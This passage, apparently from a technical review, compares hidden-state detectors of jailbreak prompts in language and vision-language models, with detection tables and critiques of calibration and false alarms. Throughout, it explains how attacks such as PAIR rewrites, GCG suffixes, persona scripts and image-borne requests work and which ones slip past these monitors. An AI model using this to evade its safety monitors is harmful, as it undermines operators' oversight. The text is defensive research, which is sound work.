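Under this rule, plain harmful requests count as familiar. A contrastive score would flag a prompt at the centre of the harmful cluster, but RTV gives it a distance of zero and leaves the model to refuse it. RTV flags prompts that resemble neither cluster. Derya and Sunar had seen this pattern in prompts with suffixes optimised against JBShield, an earlier detector. The cosines for those prompts were near zero at layer 18 and moved towards harmful values by layer 32.

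Their definition subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful one, so harmful prompts should have higher cosines than harmless ones, but they report the reverse. They may have reversed the subtraction in their code. This wouldn't affect the detector, because flipping the sign of all 15 coordinates leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

Working with 15 numbers makes calibration much easier because each covariance matrix has only 120 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for a raw state of 4,096 numbers. With only 10 prompts per cluster, Derya and Sunar needed a threshold of 11.0 to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. With 20 to 100 prompts per cluster, the threshold stayed between 4.5 and 5.2.

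They tested RTV on nine families of jailbreak, with 50 prompts from each and no jailbreaks in the calibration set.

| Attack family | Detection rate at nominal 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| SAA, DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu, Base64 | 100% each |
| IJP (jailbreaks that people posted online) | 96% |
| GCG | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 72% |
| PAIR | 58% |

DrAttack splits a request into fragments for the model to reassemble, and Puzzler hints at the request. The average over the nine families is 90%, but it depends on how many conspicuous attacks the test includes. A test with only PAIR and AutoDAN would give 65%.

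With 100 calibration prompts per cluster, RTV raised false alarms on 7% of harmless test prompts and 3% of plain harmful ones. However, Derya and Sunar set the threshold for that comparison so that 5% of the combined test set would exceed it. The figures therefore show how the false alarms divide between the two groups, but not whether a threshold chosen in advance would give a similar false-alarm rate on new prompts.

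### Why fluent rewrites are hardest to detect

RTV does worst on the two families of readable prose. Derya and Sunar report that PAIR prompts have fingerprints close to those of harmless prompts. This is partly because a rewrite that gets the model to comply has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, and the fingerprint measures little besides that tendency. A rewrite that fails may look like a plain harmful request, which RTV also passes. Some of the 21 PAIR prompts that RTV missed may therefore have posed no danger, because the model would have refused them.

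GCG suffixes also weaken the tendency to refuse, but removing the suffix leaves the plain request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls jailbreaks with no such removable part "semantic". Their text is fluent, a language model assigns it about the same probability as ordinary writing, and the attack depends on the meaning of the whole prompt. The paper groups PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG, but a PAIR prompt that reframes the whole request nearly fits this description.

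Derya and Sunar call PAIR a fundamental challenge for any detector that uses a model's representations. RTV alone is weak evidence for that, since a prompt could look ordinary on 15 cosines and still stand out elsewhere in the hidden state. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) provides broader evidence, finding that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts much less well once the harmful ones are disguised.

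Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, also looked beyond the refusal direction. They projected the hidden states at each of eight selected layers onto 64 principal components and computed a contrastive Mahalanobis score from 8,000 harmless instructions and 10,000 harmful ones. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, jailbreak prompts lay slightly towards the harmful cluster but often overlapped the harmless one. However, a separate plot for Llama-2-7B shows attacks shifted clearly away from harmless prompts at intermediate and late layers.

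Because of the overlap, TrajGuard monitors the answer instead of the prompt. A disguised request can look harmless, but an answer that complies with it has to contain the harmful content. TrajGuard scores the hidden state at each new token and raises an alarm when a running average stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row. For most attacks, the alarm came within about 18 to 33 tokens. The model then classifies the exchange as safe or unsafe. With this second stage, about 5% of attacks succeeded on average across the four models, compared with 65% without a defence.

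Without that second stage, the distance score raised too many false alarms. Liu and colleagues set its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of harmless scores, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms. They tested it on a mixture of ordinary instructions and pseudo-malicious questions, which are harmless but look dangerous. The distance score alone added 18.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, while the full system added 1.0. Alarms triggered the second stage 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per pseudo-malicious question.

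Waiting for more of the answer may not always improve detection. *Bleeding Pathways* found that, in unmodified models, the separation between harmful and harmless answers declines again after certain informative tokens.

### Changes between layers

Min and colleagues' detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), scores the change in the hidden state at each layer, then combines these scores in a second Mahalanobis distance, $D$. It needs only 200 harmless prompts, with no harmful examples or refusal direction. Its premise is that the hidden state changes smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary prompts but jumps abruptly during an attack. If $D$ exceeds the threshold, the system returns a fixed message instead of an answer. The check runs before the model starts its answer and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

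The combined distance $D$ depends on how the layers' scores usually vary together, as well as on how far each score is from its mean. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across harmless prompts. If both scores are 2 standard deviations above their means, $D$ is about 2.1, compared with 2.8 if the layers were independent. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, $D$ is about 8.9. Min and colleagues argue that an anomaly spread over correlated layers produces a high score even when no single layer stands out. In this example, that happens only if the anomaly breaks the usual pattern. Unusually small changes between layers can also raise $D$, although the method's premise concerns jumps.

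Min and colleagues tested LCF on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 50 DAN prompts, 200 GCG prompts and 50 softer role-play prompts that asked for compliance as a "creative exercise".

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN detected | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG detected | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play detected | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
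| Harmless prompts flagged | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

DAN was the easiest attack to detect on every model, which fits its long and distinctive script. Detection was worst on Llama-3-8B, where the detector missed more than a third of GCG and role-play prompts. The results look better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, but the detector also flagged many more harmless prompts, so part of the gain must come from a threshold that was looser in practice. The separation between attacks and harmless prompts also improved, with the AUROC for GCG rising from 0.912 to 0.972.

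All four false-alarm rates exceed the 10% target. In the same paper's tests on backdoors, which are behaviours planted during training and activated by a trigger, the average rates were also too high, at 12.5% to 15.7%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a calibration set of 200 prompts. Chance alone should put some models below the target, so there is probably also a bias. It could arise because their leave-one-out procedure refits only the final combining step. The means and standard deviations in the earlier steps still come from all 200 prompts, which could make those prompts look more ordinary than new ones.

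Training on labelled attacks made detection more accurate. Min and colleagues trained LLMScan, an existing detector, on examples of each jailbreak type and tested it on others of the same type. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for all three types on every model, while LCF's ranged from 0.864 to 1.000. LLMScan disables layers and replaces tokens one at a time to measure their effects, so it runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt. It may also lose its advantage on attacks with no labelled examples, which LCF is designed to detect.

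### Whole hidden states

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied Mahalanobis distance to the unprojected hidden states of a separate guard model. They trained GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to label prompts safe or unsafe. They then averaged each prompt's token states at the second-to-last layer and measured the distance from that average to the means of the safe and unsafe prompts, using a shared covariance. Like RTV, AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt that is too far from both means. Plain harmful requests again count as familiar, so the guard's ordinary safe-or-unsafe label is supposed to catch them.

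The test set had 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 from each of ten families, and 954 prompts in ordinary language, about two-thirds of them harmful. The distance score had 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary-language prompts. Yang and colleagues had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the guard's training data, which would suggest a false-alarm rate of 1%. As with LCF, new prompts looked more anomalous than those used for fitting.

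The high recall is little evidence of how well the method detects fluent attacks, because the ten families include Base64, Zulu, two ciphers, program code and long templates such as DAN, but neither PAIR nor AutoDAN. The familiar training prompts were all under 100 characters long, so the score may also partly reflect length. No jailbreaks were used to compute the means or covariance, but the guard's training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts, with an objective that pushed them apart from ordinary ones. The distance therefore measured novelty in a space already trained to separate the two.

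AdaptiveGuard also learns from the prompts it flags. It reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two updates. In that experiment, Yang and colleagues updated it only on flagged prompts that really were jailbreaks. A deployed system would also flag harmless prompts, and updating on those without checking them could teach it to block more harmless prompts like them.

### Comparing the designs

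The four detectors differ in what they measure and in what they count as suspicious.

| Detector | What it measures | Reference prompts | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTV | 15 cosines with the refusal direction | 100 harmless, 100 harmful | Prompts far from both clusters |
| LCF | Size of the change at each layer | 200 harmless | Prompts far from the harmless average |
| AdaptiveGuard | Average state at one layer of a guard model | 6,905 harmless, 12,233 harmful | Prompts far from both means |
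| TrajGuard | 64 components at each of eight layers | 8,000 harmless, 10,000 harmful | Answers that move towards the harmful cluster |

Whole hidden states retain the most information, including topic and language, so a harmless prompt can look unusual in more ways. LCF discards what earlier layers contributed, but unfamiliar wording can still affect the changes that remain. RTV discards nearly everything unrelated to refusal, which should make it less sensitive to unusual but harmless topics but also cause it to miss attacks whose refusal profile looks normal. Derya and Sunar did not test whether RTV is less sensitive to such topics, because their harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions they also used for calibration.

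Direct comparisons are scarce. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama-3-8B and found that the change between layers best separated altered from normal behaviour, but they tested backdoors rather than jailbreaks. RTV and LCF have one test in common, GCG on Llama-3-8B. RTV detected 88% of 50 prompts, while LCF detected 65.5% of 200 and raised more false alarms. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap in detection. However, the two teams used different GCG prompts, and Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying a variant of GCG.

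### What small test sets can show

Tests with 50 prompts per attack can reveal large differences. RTV detected 29 of 50 PAIR prompts and all 50 Base64 prompts. If the prompts were independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 44% to 71% for PAIR and about 93% to 100% for Base64. RTV clearly detects Base64 better than PAIR. The difference between 96% for IJP and 88% for GCG is four prompts and could be chance.

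The prompts are not fully independent. Fifty DAN prompts may combine one script with 50 different requests, so they would mostly test whether the detector recognises that script. Adding more requests would narrow the calculated interval without showing how the detector handles a new script.

Measuring false-alarm rates takes even larger samples. If a detector flags none of 100 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 harmless prompts. This precision matters because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, a detector with LCF's 22% false-alarm rate on Qwen2.5-14B would block about 2,180 harmless prompts and catch at most 100 attacks in every 10,000 prompts.

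*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates classifiers of malicious prompts on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. It holds out each dataset in turn, so every test uses a source absent from training. The same procedure would test a Mahalanobis detector more broadly and show whether it had learned what harmless prompts have in common or only the style of one collection.

The range of models is narrow as well. LCF improved from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B, but these are only two sizes in one family. Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on a 32-billion-parameter model, where about 5% of attacks succeeded, but that result includes the second-stage judge, so it does not measure the distance score alone. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama-3-8B and note that models with a different number of layers would need a new choice of layers.

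## Experiments with nearest-neighbour and subspace scores on text prompts

Nearest-neighbour detectors compare each new prompt with the closest stored references, so their scores depend heavily on which prompts the designer stores. Subspace detectors reduce the references to a few directions. The main detectors of both types that have been tested on text jailbreaks all use harmful examples, but only some include jailbreaks among those examples.

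### What a reference bank can hold

A reference bank can contain harmless prompts, plain harmful requests, known jailbreaks or a mixture.

| Contents of the bank | What it lets a detector recognise | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts only | Prompts unlike anything stored | Misses attacks that look ordinary and flags unfamiliar harmless prompts |
| Harmless prompts and plain harmful requests | Prompts whose states resemble those of a harmful request | Misses jailbreaks that hide the request well |
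| Harmless prompts and known jailbreaks | Prompts that reuse a stored technique | Misses new techniques and flags harmless prompts in a familiar jailbreak format |

When the cyberbullying request is assigned to a fictional tutor who has no rules, a bank containing the plain request could catch it if the model's hidden state still reflects what the user wants. A bank containing DAN scripts could catch it because of the persona, but might also flag a DAN script that asks for a soup recipe. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) cites existing systems at both extremes, one that models only acceptable prompts and another that compares queries in several languages with a fixed list of jailbreaks.

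### Ranks across layers

Zhang and colleagues call their nearest-neighbour detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). Its bank has 1,600 prompts, half harmless and half harmful, and none are jailbreaks. The harmless half has 600 everyday instructions from the Alpaca and Dolly collections and 200 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark that only seem malicious. The harmful half has 600 plain requests from SafeRLHF, 100 from MaliciousInstruct and 100 from AdvBench. Storing the last-token states of all the prompts at 32 layers takes about 420 megabytes for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, at two bytes per number.

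MTK's score at each layer is the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references among all 1,600. The method assumes that, as a jailbreak passes through the model, it starts near the harmful references because it contains a harmful request and ends up near the harmless ones because it gets the model to comply. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, AutoDAN prompts most resembled the harmful references at around layers 16 to 20, then moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22.

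For example, suppose a smaller bank has four harmless references (H) and four harmful ones (X), and the score is the average rank of the two nearest harmless references.

| Layer | Harmless prompt: closest references, in order | Average rank | Jailbreak: closest references, in order | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | H H X H | 1.5 | H X X H | 2.5 |
| 18 | H X H H | 2.0 | X X X H H | 4.5 |
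| 30 | H H H X | 1.5 | H H X X | 1.5 |

The two prompts have the same score at layer 30, so a detector that used only that layer could not separate them. MTK instead compares the whole sequences, (1.5, 2.0, 1.5) and (2.5, 4.5, 1.5).

MTK identifies abnormal sequences with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector made of random decision trees. Each tree splits the harmless sequences into two groups at a random cut-off within the range of ranks at a randomly chosen layer, then keeps splitting each group in the same way. A typical sequence needs many splits before it is alone, while an extreme one needs few. In the example, almost any cut at layer 18 would group the jailbreak with only a handful of unusual harmless sequences, so few more splits would be needed to isolate it. The fewer splits a sequence needs on average across the trees, the higher its anomaly score. MTK fits 500 trees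 to harmless sequences only, so the final decision is one-class even though the ranks depend on harmful references.

Ranks also limit the effect of unfamiliarity alone. If a prompt resembled nothing in the bank, and harmless and harmful references were therefore mixed at random in its ordering, its ten nearest harmless references would have an average rank of about 11, where the possible range is 5.5 to 805.5. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit. In practice the mixing may not be random, because an unfamiliar harmless prompt could happen to lie nearer the harmful references.

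### How well the ranks separate jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten attacks, using 500 jailbreaks per attack and 500 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench and ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. They compared MTK with five other detectors that need access to the model's internals. HiddenDetect measures similarity to a refusal vector, and HSF is the small last-layer classifier described earlier. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff use gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to small changes. SaP learns the boundaries of a safe region at one layer.

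| Mean AUROC over ten attacks | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| HSF | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.808 | 0.710 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| SaP | 0.633 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.532 |

MTK had the highest mean AUROC on every model and was the most consistent. Its lowest AUROC for any combination of model and attack was 0.835, for SAA on Vicuna-7B, where HSF reached 0.976. GradSafe ranged from 0.979 for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B to 0.012 for SAA on Vicuna-7B. However, the other detectors ran with the settings recommended in their papers, while MTK's bank included prompts from OR-Bench, one of the two sources of harmless test prompts. This shared source may explain part of MTK's lead.

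MTK detected fluent attacks almost as well as conspicuous ones. Its AUROC was 0.922 to 0.977 on PAIR and 0.891 to 0.944 on PAP, which uses persuasion. RTV, the detector based on 15 refusal cosines, caught only 58% of PAIR prompts on Llama-3-8B. One possible reason for the difference is that MTK compares whole hidden states with a bank of harmful requests, so a rewritten request may still lie near requests on the same topic even when its alignment with the refusal direction is ordinary. The two results use different metrics, though, and an AUROC of 0.940 is compatible with a wide range of detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

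Zhang and colleagues report detection rates at several false-alarm rates only for GCG.

| False-alarm rate | MTK | HiddenDetect | HSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 31% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% | 43% |

If one prompt in 100 were a GCG attack, MTK at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 74 of the 100 attacks in every 10,000 prompts and raise 99 false alarms. At a 5% rate, it would catch 93 and raise 495. The top row of the table is unreliable because 500 harmless prompts are too few to measure a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which would be half a prompt.

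### The size and make-up of the bank

Changing the size of the reference bank had a large effect when the bank was small. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by varying the number of references per class and averaging the AUROC over AutoDAN, DrAttack and GCG.

| References per class | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.838 |
| 800 | 0.938 |
| 1,200 | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | 0.906 |

Most of the improvement as the bank grew from 200 to 800 came from DrAttack and GCG. AutoDAN changed little, from 0.912 to 0.927. Zhang and colleagues write that banks above 800 bring only marginal gains, but their averages fall slightly, possibly because MTK averages the ten nearest harmless references whatever the size of the bank. As the bank grows, those ten cover a smaller neighbourhood, and a few stray harmless references near an attack can make it look normal.

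The choice of anomaly detector mattered about as much. Replacing the isolation forest with PCA, which amounts to a subspace score on the rank sequences, lowered the average on the same three attacks to 0.814. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the harmless sequences, gave 0.878. The default bank size and anomaly detector were the best of those tried. If Zhang and colleagues chose them using these same attacks, the main results are somewhat inflated.

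They also state that the bank and the test prompts come from different datasets, which rules out leakage between them, but the sources partly overlap. OR-Bench supplies harmless prompts to both, and AdvBench supplies both 100 of the bank's harmful requests and the requests used to build the test attacks. AdvBench has only 520 requests, so 500 jailbreaks each built from a different request would have to reuse at least 80 of the 100 in the bank. A jailbreak might then look suspicious because the bank contains the request it was built from.

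Another of their experiments suggests that this overlap mattered little. They built banks from one harmless and one harmful source at a time and tested them on Llama-2-7B.

| Harmful source | Alpaca | Dolly | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.894 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.818 |

With Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless source, the AdvBench banks did slightly worse than the SafeRLHF banks, though they should have done best if shared requests explained MTK's success. Changing the harmless source had a larger effect. With SafeRLHF as the harmful source, switching from Dolly (instructions written by people) to UltraChat (conversations) lowered the AUROC by 0.111. An operator would therefore need to choose the harmless half of the bank as carefully as the harmful half.

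### Prototypes in place of a full bank

Qiu and Li replace the individual references with at most 24 averages, which they call prototypes. Their detector, Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference (JDPI), gets its vectors from a separate sentence encoder, a small network that turns text into an embedding, rather than from the protected model's hidden states. A customer without access to those hidden states could therefore run it, but it cannot detect how the protected model processes a prompt. Its scoring rule would work equally well on hidden states.

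Qiu and Li first retrain the encoder on pairs of labelled examples, which pulls two harmful or two harmless texts together and pushes mixed pairs apart. They then sort the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, do the same for the harmless ones, and take each cluster's average as a prototype. With $d_{\text{harmful}}$ and $d_{\text{harmless}}$ as the cosine distances from a new prompt to the nearest prototype of each class, the score is

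$$p = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{harmful}}/T}}{e^{-d_{\text{harmful}}/T}+e^{-d_{\text{harmless}}/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_{\text{harmless}}-d_{\text{harmful}})/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score changes. The right-hand form shows that $p$ depends only on the difference between the two distances, so JDPI is a contrastive detector. Changing $T$ never alters the order in which it ranks prompts.

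The tests used single prompts from three collections, with a separately trained encoder for each. WildGuardMix mixes plain and disguised requests. All of WildJailbreak's test prompts, including the harmless ones, are written in the style of a jailbreak. TomGibbs uses ciphers that replace one word with another.

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
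| WildGuardMix | 94.1% | 0.986 | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 95.2% | 0.990 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| TomGibbs | 89.7% | 0.964 | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The WildJailbreak result is the most informative because a detector that relied only on the style of a jailbreak would also flag the harmless half. JDPI must have used something closer to the content of the request.

It learned that distinction from labels. With the original encoder, its accuracy was about 79% on both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. A simple linear classifier on the retrained vectors did slightly better than the prototypes, at 94.4% and 95.5%. JDPI's advantage is that it needs fewer labelled examples, about 15,800 instead of 51,800 on WildGuardMix. That is still far more than the 1,600 references in MTK's bank.

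JDPI's accuracy fell sharply on prompt collections it had not been fitted to. When Qiu and Li fitted it to WildGuardMix and tested it on TomGibbs, its accuracy was 77.5%, and it flagged 42% of harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt in that test set would have scored 63.4%. When they fitted it to TomGibbs and tested it on WildJailbreak, its accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 51.8% for flagging everything. Accuracy was 91% to 92% when they fitted it to either WildGuardMix or WildJailbreak and tested it on the other, but those two collections share some prompts.

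Qiu and Li also tried to sharpen the prototypes by training the encoder to separate different groups of harmful prompts from one another. The groups became more distinct, but harmful and harmless prompts as a whole moved closer together, and the AUROC on WildGuardMix fell from 0.986 to 0.961 after five rounds.

### JBShield's two directions

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than MTK, reduces the references to a toxic direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a jailbreak direction, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The detector flags a prompt only if it scores highly on both.

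To find the toxic direction, the designer randomly pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones and subtracts the harmless prompt's last-token state from the harmful prompt's. These differences form the rows of a matrix $D$. The toxic direction $v_{\text{toxic}}$ is the first right singular vector of $D$, the direction that accounts for the most of the differences' total squared length. If most of the differences point roughly the same way, $v_{\text{toxic}}$ is close to their average, which is the refusal direction. The jailbreak direction $v_{\text{jail}}$ comes from the same calculation on pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. Each direction uses the layer where its two types of prompt have the lowest average cosine similarity.

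For a new prompt with states $h$ and $h'$ at the two layers, the scores are

$$s_{\text{toxic}} = \cos\left(h-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\,v_{\text{toxic}}\right), \qquad s_{\text{jail}} = \cos\left(h'-\mu_{\text{harmful}},\,v_{\text{jail}}\right)$$

where $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ are the mean states of the harmless and harmful references. Both scores measure the direction of the displacement and ignore its length, so a prompt doesn't have to be far from the reference mean to score highly.

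JBShield separates harmful content from jailbreak attempts by flagging a prompt only when it scores highly on both the toxic and jailbreak directions. A plain harmful request should score highly only on the toxic direction, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it. A DAN script that asks for a soup recipe should score highly only on the jailbreak direction, so it passes too.

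To interpret the directions, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found the words in the model's vocabulary that align with them most closely. In a late layer of Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful requests matched "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction matched "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, and "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN. They conclude that the model still recognises the harmful content of a jailbreak. The evidence for this is good for GCG and PAIR, whose toxic directions also matched "caution" and "warning", but weaker for other attacks. The toxic direction for Base64 matched "decode", and the one for Puzzler, an attack that hints at the request, matched fragments with no clear meaning.

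### What 30 jailbreaks per family add

JBShield needs examples of each attack it is meant to detect. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues used 30 jailbreaks per family, along with 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. They report an average accuracy of 95% over five models and nine attacks. Derya and Sunar list its results on Llama-3-8B beside those of RTV, which they fitted without jailbreaks.

| Attack | JBShield accuracy, Mistral-7B | JBShield accuracy, Llama-3-8B | RTV detection rate, Llama-3-8B |
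|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzler | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| SAA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Zulu | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| GCG | 97% | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| IJP | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| PAIR | 84% | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 82% | 97% | 100% |

On Llama-3-8B, JBShield outperforms RTV by 25 percentage points on AutoDAN, 19 on PAIR and 10 on GCG. On the other six attacks, RTV does about as well or slightly better. Examples of an attack thus seem to help most when the attack is written in fluent prose, which is also where detectors without such examples have the most trouble.

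The two Llama-3-8B columns measure slightly different things. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 50 prompts per attack, but a figure such as 91% can't be a detection rate on 50 prompts, because that would be 45.5 detections. They call JBShield's PAIR result an accuracy, so it probably counts correct decisions on other prompts as well as on jailbreaks.

On PAIR jailbreaks against Mistral-7B, JBShield had an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.86. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, these figures imply that it caught more than 90% of PAIR prompts but also flagged between 22% and 33% of the rest. With only 10 calibration examples per class, its accuracy was 55% and its F1 score 0.18, which implies that it caught about 10% of PAIR prompts and raised almost no false alarms. JBShield sets each threshold to maximise the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on its few calibration prompts.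 Because the false-alarm rate isn't fixed in advance, small changes in the examples can move it from flagging far too many prompts to flagging far too few.

Adding more examples did not always improve accuracy. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 50 per class, accuracy on Mistral-7B fell from 90% to 81% for IJP and from 87% to 78% for DrAttack. A single direction may describe IJP prompts poorly because they come from many different people online and vary so much.

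A more basic limitation is that JBShield has a separate jailbreak direction, layer and threshold for each attack family. As Derya and Sunar point out, this assumes that the defender knows which kind of attack is coming. A defender who didn't know could run all nine versions and flag a prompt if any of them fired. That would give a harmless prompt nine chances to trigger the jailbreak test, although it would still need a high toxic score to raise a false alarm. For most attacks, the calibration and test prompts also come from the same attack software, so the results measure how well JBShield recognises more output from a known generator, not how well it would handle a new attack.

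### Tensor factors

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use the hidden states at every token of the prompt, whereas MTK and JBShield use only those at the last token. At each layer, they stack the states of all prompts into a three-dimensional array (a tensor) and approximate it with 20 components:

$$X_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{jr}$$

Here $X_{ntj}$ is coordinate $j$ of the hidden state at token $t$ of prompt $n$. Each component has one weight per prompt, one per token position and one per coordinate. The 20 weights $a_{n1}, \dots, a_{n20}$ therefore summarise how prompt $n$ differs from the others. A small classifier, trained on prompts labelled as jailbreaks or harmless, classifies each prompt from these weights. The method is closer to a trained probe on a compressed state than to a distance score.

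Kadali and Papalexakis applied the tensor method to eight models and found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts were clearly separable in all of them, often from early layers. Three of the models had received no safety training, and another was "abliterated", meaning its developers had removed its tendency to refuse. The signal therefore can't depend entirely on refusal. It may come from the form of the prompts, since the jailbreaks were mostly persona scripts and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules. Length could also contribute, because short prompts have to be padded to equal length for the tensor.

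They then used the classifier to disrupt jailbreaks in the abliterated version of Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they skipped every layer at which the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks from producing a harmful answer and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention blocks stopped 61 jailbreaks. They counted garbled or truncated text as a successful defence, so some of the 78 may reflect damage to the model's ability to write.

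Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona scripts that repeat their instructions throughout the prompt. All 100 test jailbreaks came from the same online collection as the training jailbreaks, although Kadali and Papalexakis kept the two sets separate. Neither set included GCG's optimised suffixes or PAIR's fluent rewrites, so it is unknown whether these attacks produce a similar pattern in the hidden states.

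## Experiments with image-borne jailbreaks in vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so an attacker can put some or all of a forbidden request in an image, where a text-only filter will miss it. A detector based on hidden states might still catch it, because the model has to combine the image with the text before it can answer.

### How a picture enters the prompt

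A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A much smaller network converts these vectors to the length of the language model's token vectors, and the software inserts them among the vectors for the words. LLaVA-1.5, an early version of an open model used in most of these experiments, turns a picture into 576 image tokens. The language model's layers process image and text tokens in the same way. The last token of the prompt can attend to all of them, so detectors can use the last-token state as they do for text.

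The simplest image attacks, such as FigStep, put the words of the request in a picture. Other attacks split the meaning between picture and text. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?", which would be harmless beside a picture of a bookcase.

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "structure-based" attacks, which hide a request in visual form, from perturbation-based attacks, which make small changes to a picture's pixels. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate changes that make the model more likely to comply while the picture still looks ordinary to a person.

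Three collections of attacks recur in the experiments. MM-SafetyBench and JailbreakV-28K include typographic pictures, pictures generated with Stable Diffusion, and mixtures of the two. FigImg pairs typographic pictures with prompts on ten harmful topics.

### HiddenDetect and the words of refusal

HiddenDetect measures how strongly a prompt's hidden states point towards refusal words. Jiang and colleagues collected a model's answers to harmful combinations of picture and text, and listed common refusal words such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". They then converted the last-token state at each layer into scores for words, and added any other refusal words that ranked in the top five.

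To score a new prompt, HiddenDetect multiplies the last-token state at layer $\ell$ by the model's output matrix. This gives a vector $z_\ell$ with one score for every word in the vocabulary. The detector compares it with a vector $r$ that has a 1 for each of the $m$ refusal words and a 0 everywhere else:

$$F_\ell = \cos(z_\ell, r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}\,\lVert z_\ell\rVert}\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{refusal words}} z_{\ell,w}$$

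$F_\ell$ is high when the refusal words score high relative to the whole vocabulary. HiddenDetect's final score is the sum of $F_\ell$ over a range of layers that separated a few harmful and harmless examples better than the last layer did. Lombardo and colleagues showed that the output matrix predicts the next token poorly from earlier layers, but HiddenDetect only needs scores that differ consistently between harmful and harmless prompts.

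Jiang and colleagues also used $F_\ell$ to study why pictures help attackers. The refusal signal was strong across the layers for direct harmful requests, but it was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks. Adding a generated picture delayed the peak further, and attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. The researchers suggest that the model first has to combine the picture and text to identify the request, which leaves fewer layers in which a refusal can form. The evidence is correlational, so the delay may accompany successful attacks without causing them.

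This finding also points to a weakness in HiddenDetect, which flags prompts with a strong refusal signal, because a successful jailbreak weakens that signal. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on LLaVA, the detector's AUROC was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench but 0.846 on FigImg. On Qwen-VL, another open model, the scores were 0.910 and 0.764. GradSafe, which uses gradients, came second on both collections and both models, with 0.889 and 0.760 on LLaVA.

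### JailDAM's autoencoder

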